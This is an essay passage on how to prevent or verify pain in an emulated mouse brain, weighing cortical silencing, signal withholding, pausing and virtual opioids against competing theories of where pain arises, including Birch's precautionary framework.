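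Silencing the parabrachial nucleus is a poor choice for someone who accepts the cortical view, because the spinothalamic tract would still carry the burn signal through the thalamus to the cortex. Silencing only the cortical pain areas would leave the subcortical pathways active, which is a problem if pain doesn't need the cortex. Even if the experimenter silenced both, signals could still travel from the spinal cord to the periaqueductal grey and the thalamus, and from the thalamus to any cortex left running.

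Suppressing arousal generally enough should block pain whether or not pain needs the cortex. Making the mouse limp isn't enough, because Devor's limp rats may have been dreaming. If the brainstem produces pain, a virtual anaesthetic that acted only on the cortex would work no better than silencing the cortex. In software, the experimenter could make every neuron less excitable at once, more evenly than any drug does, but pausing the run might work just as well.

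Pausing the emulation is the only intervention that can be trusted to stop pain without a theory of pain, provided that feeling depends on the emulation's activity. But a pause only postpones distress. If an operator paused an emulated mouse during a burn and restarted it a week later, the mouse would, from its own point of view, go straight from one moment of pain to the next. Running the program slowly wouldn't help either, because the mouse's brain would slow down along with everything else.

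Pauses are more useful for keeping an experiment short. The experimenter could let the burn signal reach the brain, stop the program after a fraction of a second of the mouse's time, and study the stored activity for as long as she liked. Sandberg notes in Live Science that people can stop or delete emulations and restore them from backups. Restoring a backup made before the burn would spare the mouse the memory and the sore paw, but wouldn't undo what it had already felt.

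### What the cortex was holding back

Silencing the cortex could be counterproductive, because many of the fibres that leave it excite cells that inhibit other cells. Without that excitation, more of the burn signal may reach the brainstem, and the mouse's defensive circuits may become as easy to trigger as those of Bard's cats.

If pain needs the cortex, the loss of restraint doesn't matter morally, because the mouse feels nothing even if it thrashes about. If subcortical structures are enough, silencing the cortex doesn't prevent the pain and makes it worse, because the mouse gets a stronger burn signal and a more excitable alarm system, and it no longer has a cortex that might distract it or lead it to expect relief.

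An emulation allows a partial remedy that surgery doesn't. The experimenter could record the signals leaving the cortex while the mouse is comfortable, then silence the cortical cells and replay those signals along their outgoing fibres. The structures below would receive their usual restraint, but the cortex wouldn't process the burn. The remedy is only partial because a real mouse's cortex may damp down pain more strongly during an injury, while the replayed signals would stay at their resting level.

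Opioids relieve pain by binding to receptors on particular neurons and making those neurons less likely to fire or release their transmitters, which changes activity in the rest of the circuit. To give an emulated mouse morphine, a modeller has to know which cells carry the receptors, reproduce what the receptors do, and include the regions those cells act on.

Virtual morphine may not work in an emulation without a forebrain, just as morphine fails to quieten decerebrate rats after formalin. If Devor and Baron are right about where pain arises, a laboratory that emulated only a brainstem, gave it virtual morphine and assumed it was comfortable could be badly wrong.

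An experimenter can't assume that the effects of silencing the cortex and giving a virtual opioid will add up. Morphine injected into the cortex relieves pain in rats, so some of the drug's effect depends on cortical circuits, and silencing them may remove part of that effect. She would be safer modelling the drug's action in the dorsal horn, where opioids reduce the signal before it reaches the brain.

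### A worked example with invented figures

Whether it is reasonable to rely on cortical silencing depends on how likely it is that subcortical structures are enough to produce pain. Let *p* be the experimenter's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that they are. Suppose an untreated run would cause 100 units of distress. All the figures here are invented only to illustrate how the choice depends on *p*.

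To give cortical silencing its best chance, suppose that she silences the whole cortex and not just the pain areas. If subcortical structures aren't enough, 10% of the distress remains, perhaps because the silencing takes a moment to work. If they are enough, all of it remains. The expected remainder is

0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*.

Withholding injury signals leaves 20% on either view, because the mouse may still be frightened or short of air. At *p* = 0.3, silencing the cortex would leave an expected 37%. The two methods leave equal amounts when 0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.2, at a *p* of about 0.11. So even someone who thinks the cortical view is 85% likely to be right (*p* = 0.15) should prefer to withhold the signals, if these figures are roughly correct.

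The result depends on how much worse cortical silencing does than withholding when it fails. Silencing leaves half as much distress as withholding if pain needs the cortex, but five times as much if it doesn't. The table adds two variations. In the first, the experimenter combines the two methods, and if pain needs the cortex, silencing removes nine-tenths of the distress that withholding leaves. In the second, if pain doesn't need the cortex, losing the cortex's restraint raises distress by half.

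| Intervention | Left if subcortical structures aren't enough | Left if they are | Expected remainder at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the cortex | 10% | 100% | 37% |
| Withhold injury signals | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Do both | 2% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Silence the cortex, with loss of restraint | 10% | 150% | 52% |

Doing both looks best, but loss of restraint could make that option worse too. If it raised the remainder from 20% to 30%, the combination's expected remainder at *p* = 0.3 would be 10.4%, still lower than for withholding alone. Above a *p* of about 0.64, the combination would be worse. Someone fairly confident that the brainstem can suffer should therefore leave the cortex on.

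The example so far assumes that 80% of the distress begins with signals from the burn, but in an emulation much of it could begin inside the brain. The brainstem monitors carbon dioxide in the blood, for example, so a modeller has to supply a value for it. If the value is too high, the mouse might spend the whole run feeling that it was suffocating. Errors in copying the thalamus might produce something like the central pain that can follow a stroke.

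Let *f* be the share of distress that begins with injury signals, and suppose that withholding them removes exactly that share. Withholding then leaves 1 − *f* of the distress, and it beats cortical silencing only when *f* is greater than 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which is 63% at *p* = 0.3. If only a quarter of the distress comes from the burn, withholding leaves 75% and cortical silencing is expected to leave 37%. Cortical silencing then becomes the better choice unless *p* is above about 0.72.

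Someone who thinks that *p* is 0.3 and that most distress begins inside the brain therefore has a reason to silence the cortex, but a better reason to look for the causes of the distress. Correcting the carbon dioxide value would end the air hunger whether or not it depends on the cortex, and would also improve the emulation. The calculation omits this option because it compares only the interventions someone has thought of.

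The calculation also covers only one run. Emulations are easy to copy, so a laboratory may repeat an experiment many times if a treatment leaves little distress but ruins the data. If cortical silencing leaves 37% of the distress but distorts the mouse's behaviour so much that the laboratory needs four runs to get an answer, the expected total is 148% of the distress of one untreated run.

### A cortex or a brainstem alone

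Researchers will probably emulate parts of a mouse's brain before they emulate all of it. One laboratory might model only the cortex, and another only the regions below it. If pain needs the cortex, only the cortical model could be in pain. If feelings arise below the cortex, as Solms and Panksepp believe, the subcortical model is more likely to suffer, and the cortical model may process information about a burn without finding it unpleasant.

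Each risk depends on more than the probability that the corresponding view is true. The cortical view says that pain requires a cortex, but a cortex alone might not be enough, because without input from the brainstem it might be in a state like coma. Modellers who want realistic activity would probably supply artificial arousal signals, though, and might restore the missing condition without realising it. Pain might also depend on signals looping between the cortex and the structures below it, in which case neither model would feel pain until somebody connected them.

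The safety of the subcortical model depends a lot on which structures the laboratory leaves out. Leaving out the hypothalamus should make the model safer on Merker's theory or Solms and Panksepp's, but would make little difference on Devor and Baron's.

Behaviour would be a particularly bad guide to pain here. Connected to a virtual body, the subcortical model would squeal, struggle and try to bite, since even decerebrate rats do, and observers would feel sorry for it. A cortical model might do nothing visible, because the circuits that organise squealing and struggling lie in the brainstem. Discover reports that the legal scholar Hank Greely is similarly concerned that people wouldn't recognise suffering in brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, because they have no body to express pain.

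According to Gizmodo, an emulated brain also needs a body and an environment to work properly, because it builds its picture of the world from the senses. Cutting off sensory input may cause pain. Some people feel severe pain in a limb they have lost, and a cortical model that received no signals from a body might feel something similar. Giving it a steady signal like that from an uninjured body might be kinder than giving it none.

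Both laboratories could take simple precautions. The one with the subcortical model could leave out nociceptive input unless it was studying pain. The one with the cortical model could do the same at the thalamus, and could also leave out the back of the insula, where stimulation most often causes pain in people. Researchers have mapped the visual cortex in more detail than any other part of the mouse brain, and a model of that area alone seems unlikely to feel pain on either view.

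### Calm, or only quiet

A mouse that sits quietly on a virtual hot plate may be comfortable, or it may be in agony but unable to move because of the experimenter's block. LeDoux's rats stopped freezing but their blood pressure still rose, so they would have looked calm to anyone who watched only their movements.

Blocks early in the pain pathway, near the skin, are easier to verify by recording inside the emulation, and they depend less on a theory of where pain is produced. If a researcher silences the dorsal horn's output in an emulated mouse with a burn, activity in the parabrachial nucleus, amygdala and cortex should match that of an unburnt mouse. She can check this without deciding which of these regions produces pain, because no sign of the burn should reach any of them. If she silences the cortex instead, the brainstem still carries the full burn signal. Her recordings will show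 that signal, but people will go on disagreeing about whether the mouse feels it.

She also needs to know what pain looks like in a mouse's neural activity. Existing recordings from living mice would be a better source than burning an untreated emulation, which would cause the suffering she wants to prevent. But the recordings will be incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues say that, speculative ideas aside, no current or easily foreseeable technology could record all of a mouse's neurons at once at useful speed. Modellers will therefore have to predict much of the brain's activity from its structure, and for most cells nobody will have a recording from a living mouse to compare with the emulation.

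One test is possible only in software. While the treated mouse is on the hot plate, the experimenter copies it and removes the block from the copy. If she had blocked only the mouse's movements, the copy should show signs of distress almost at once, before new signals from the paw can reach its brain. If she had blocked the signal near the skin, the copy should stay calm until those signals arrive, and she can pause it before they do. The test is less informative about cortical silencing, because switching the cortex back on would give the copy both a new source of distress and a new way to express it.

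Copying an emulation raises a moral problem of its own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) asks whether the developers of an emulated person called Emma could avoid wrongfully destroying her by saving backups. It answers that backups would reduce that risk, but that making them would wrongfully create more minds. A copy that exists for a tenth of a second to show whether a block has failed raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

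A gentler check is to test the mouse's memory. A mouse that found the hot plate awful should usually avoid it later, when the plate is cold and the block is off. The experimenter may not need to run the mouse again, because learning changes the strength of connections between neurons, and she can compare those strengths before and after the test. A change in the amygdala like the one that follows a painful shock would suggest that the block had hidden the distress without preventing it. Finding no such change would be weaker evidence that there was no distress, since the block might have interfered with learning.

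It matters who runs these checks. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that the company that owns Emma has an incentive to prevent the appearance that she is suffering, which isn't the same as preventing the suffering. Even an honest team could accidentally remove only the appearance. If engineers adjust a virtual painkiller until a computer's rating of the mouse's face and posture falls to zero, they may have relieved its pain or only relaxed its face. They could guard against this by keeping one measure, such as stress hormones, out of the design work and checking it afterward.

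Editing an emulation also weakens the reason for trusting it as a guide. Sandberg's principle is to treat an emulated mouse like a mouse, but one with a silenced cortex and replayed signals isn't much like any mouse that has lived. Signs of distress that researchers learned to read in normal animals may mean something else in this one. Sandberg's exception for countervailing evidence was about a copy that had come out badly, not a good copy whose activity is unusual because an experimenter silenced its cortex. The closest counterpart to that edited copy is a decorticate mouse, and whether a decorticate mouse suffers is the question the experimenter started with.

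### Birch on precaution

Someone has to decide what to do with the emulation before neuroscientists agree about decorticate mice. For such decisions, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) recommends in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that we ask whether something is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither" instead of asking whether it is sentient. By sentience he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

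Something is a sentience candidate if reasonable, informed people take the possibility of its sentience seriously, even without proof or a probability above one half. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of his book, quotes two principles that follow from this approach. The first is that suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people took too few precautions for the risk. The second is that anyone who creates a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions are proportionate is reckless or negligent.

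A faithful emulation of a whole mouse would be a strong candidate for sentience. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that emulating an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI, and he worries that people might create it by accident, long before they realise they have. Silencing the emulation's cortex wouldn't obviously rule out sentience, because Merker, Solms and Devor give reasons for thinking that a brain without a cortex can feel, and their opponents haven't refuted them. On this approach, an experimenter can't justify burning the emulated mouse just because she finds the view that pain needs a cortex more convincing.

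Birch's approach makes some decisions easy, though it doesn't specify exactly what she should do instead. Withholding injury signals from an emulated mouse in a maze has almost no downside, so failing to do it would be negligent. If she is studying the injury itself, she would have to show that the research is worth doing, that a shorter run or a spinal cord model wouldn't answer the question, and that her precautions don't all depend on one theory of where pain arises. Silencing the cortex alone would not meet that last condition.

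Farhan Lakhany objects that Birch's framework can't both guide action and stay neutral between theories of consciousness, though Birch claims it does both. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position. If a reasonable position is enough to make something a sentience candidate, every plant and bacterium qualifies and the framework can't guide action. If Birch also requires scientific evidence of a kind that biopsychists consider irrelevant, he is no longer neutral.

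The objection has some force, but it is weaker here than for plants. The case for suffering in a decorticate mouse rests on brain circuits and behaviour, which is the sort of evidence Birch wants to use. His neutrality is harder to maintain on whether software can feel at all. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can have experiences won't be persuaded by any evidence about circuits. Birch can still ask that person to accept precautions that take little effort, because other reasonable people disagree.

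Present law wouldn't require even those. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, but notes that the act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. An emulated mouse would probably get no more protection than a real one. He suggests letting people sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep part of the damages, so that they have a reason to look for abuse. He admits that they might then want abuse to happen, and that it would be extremely hard to establish whether an animal emulation was conscious.
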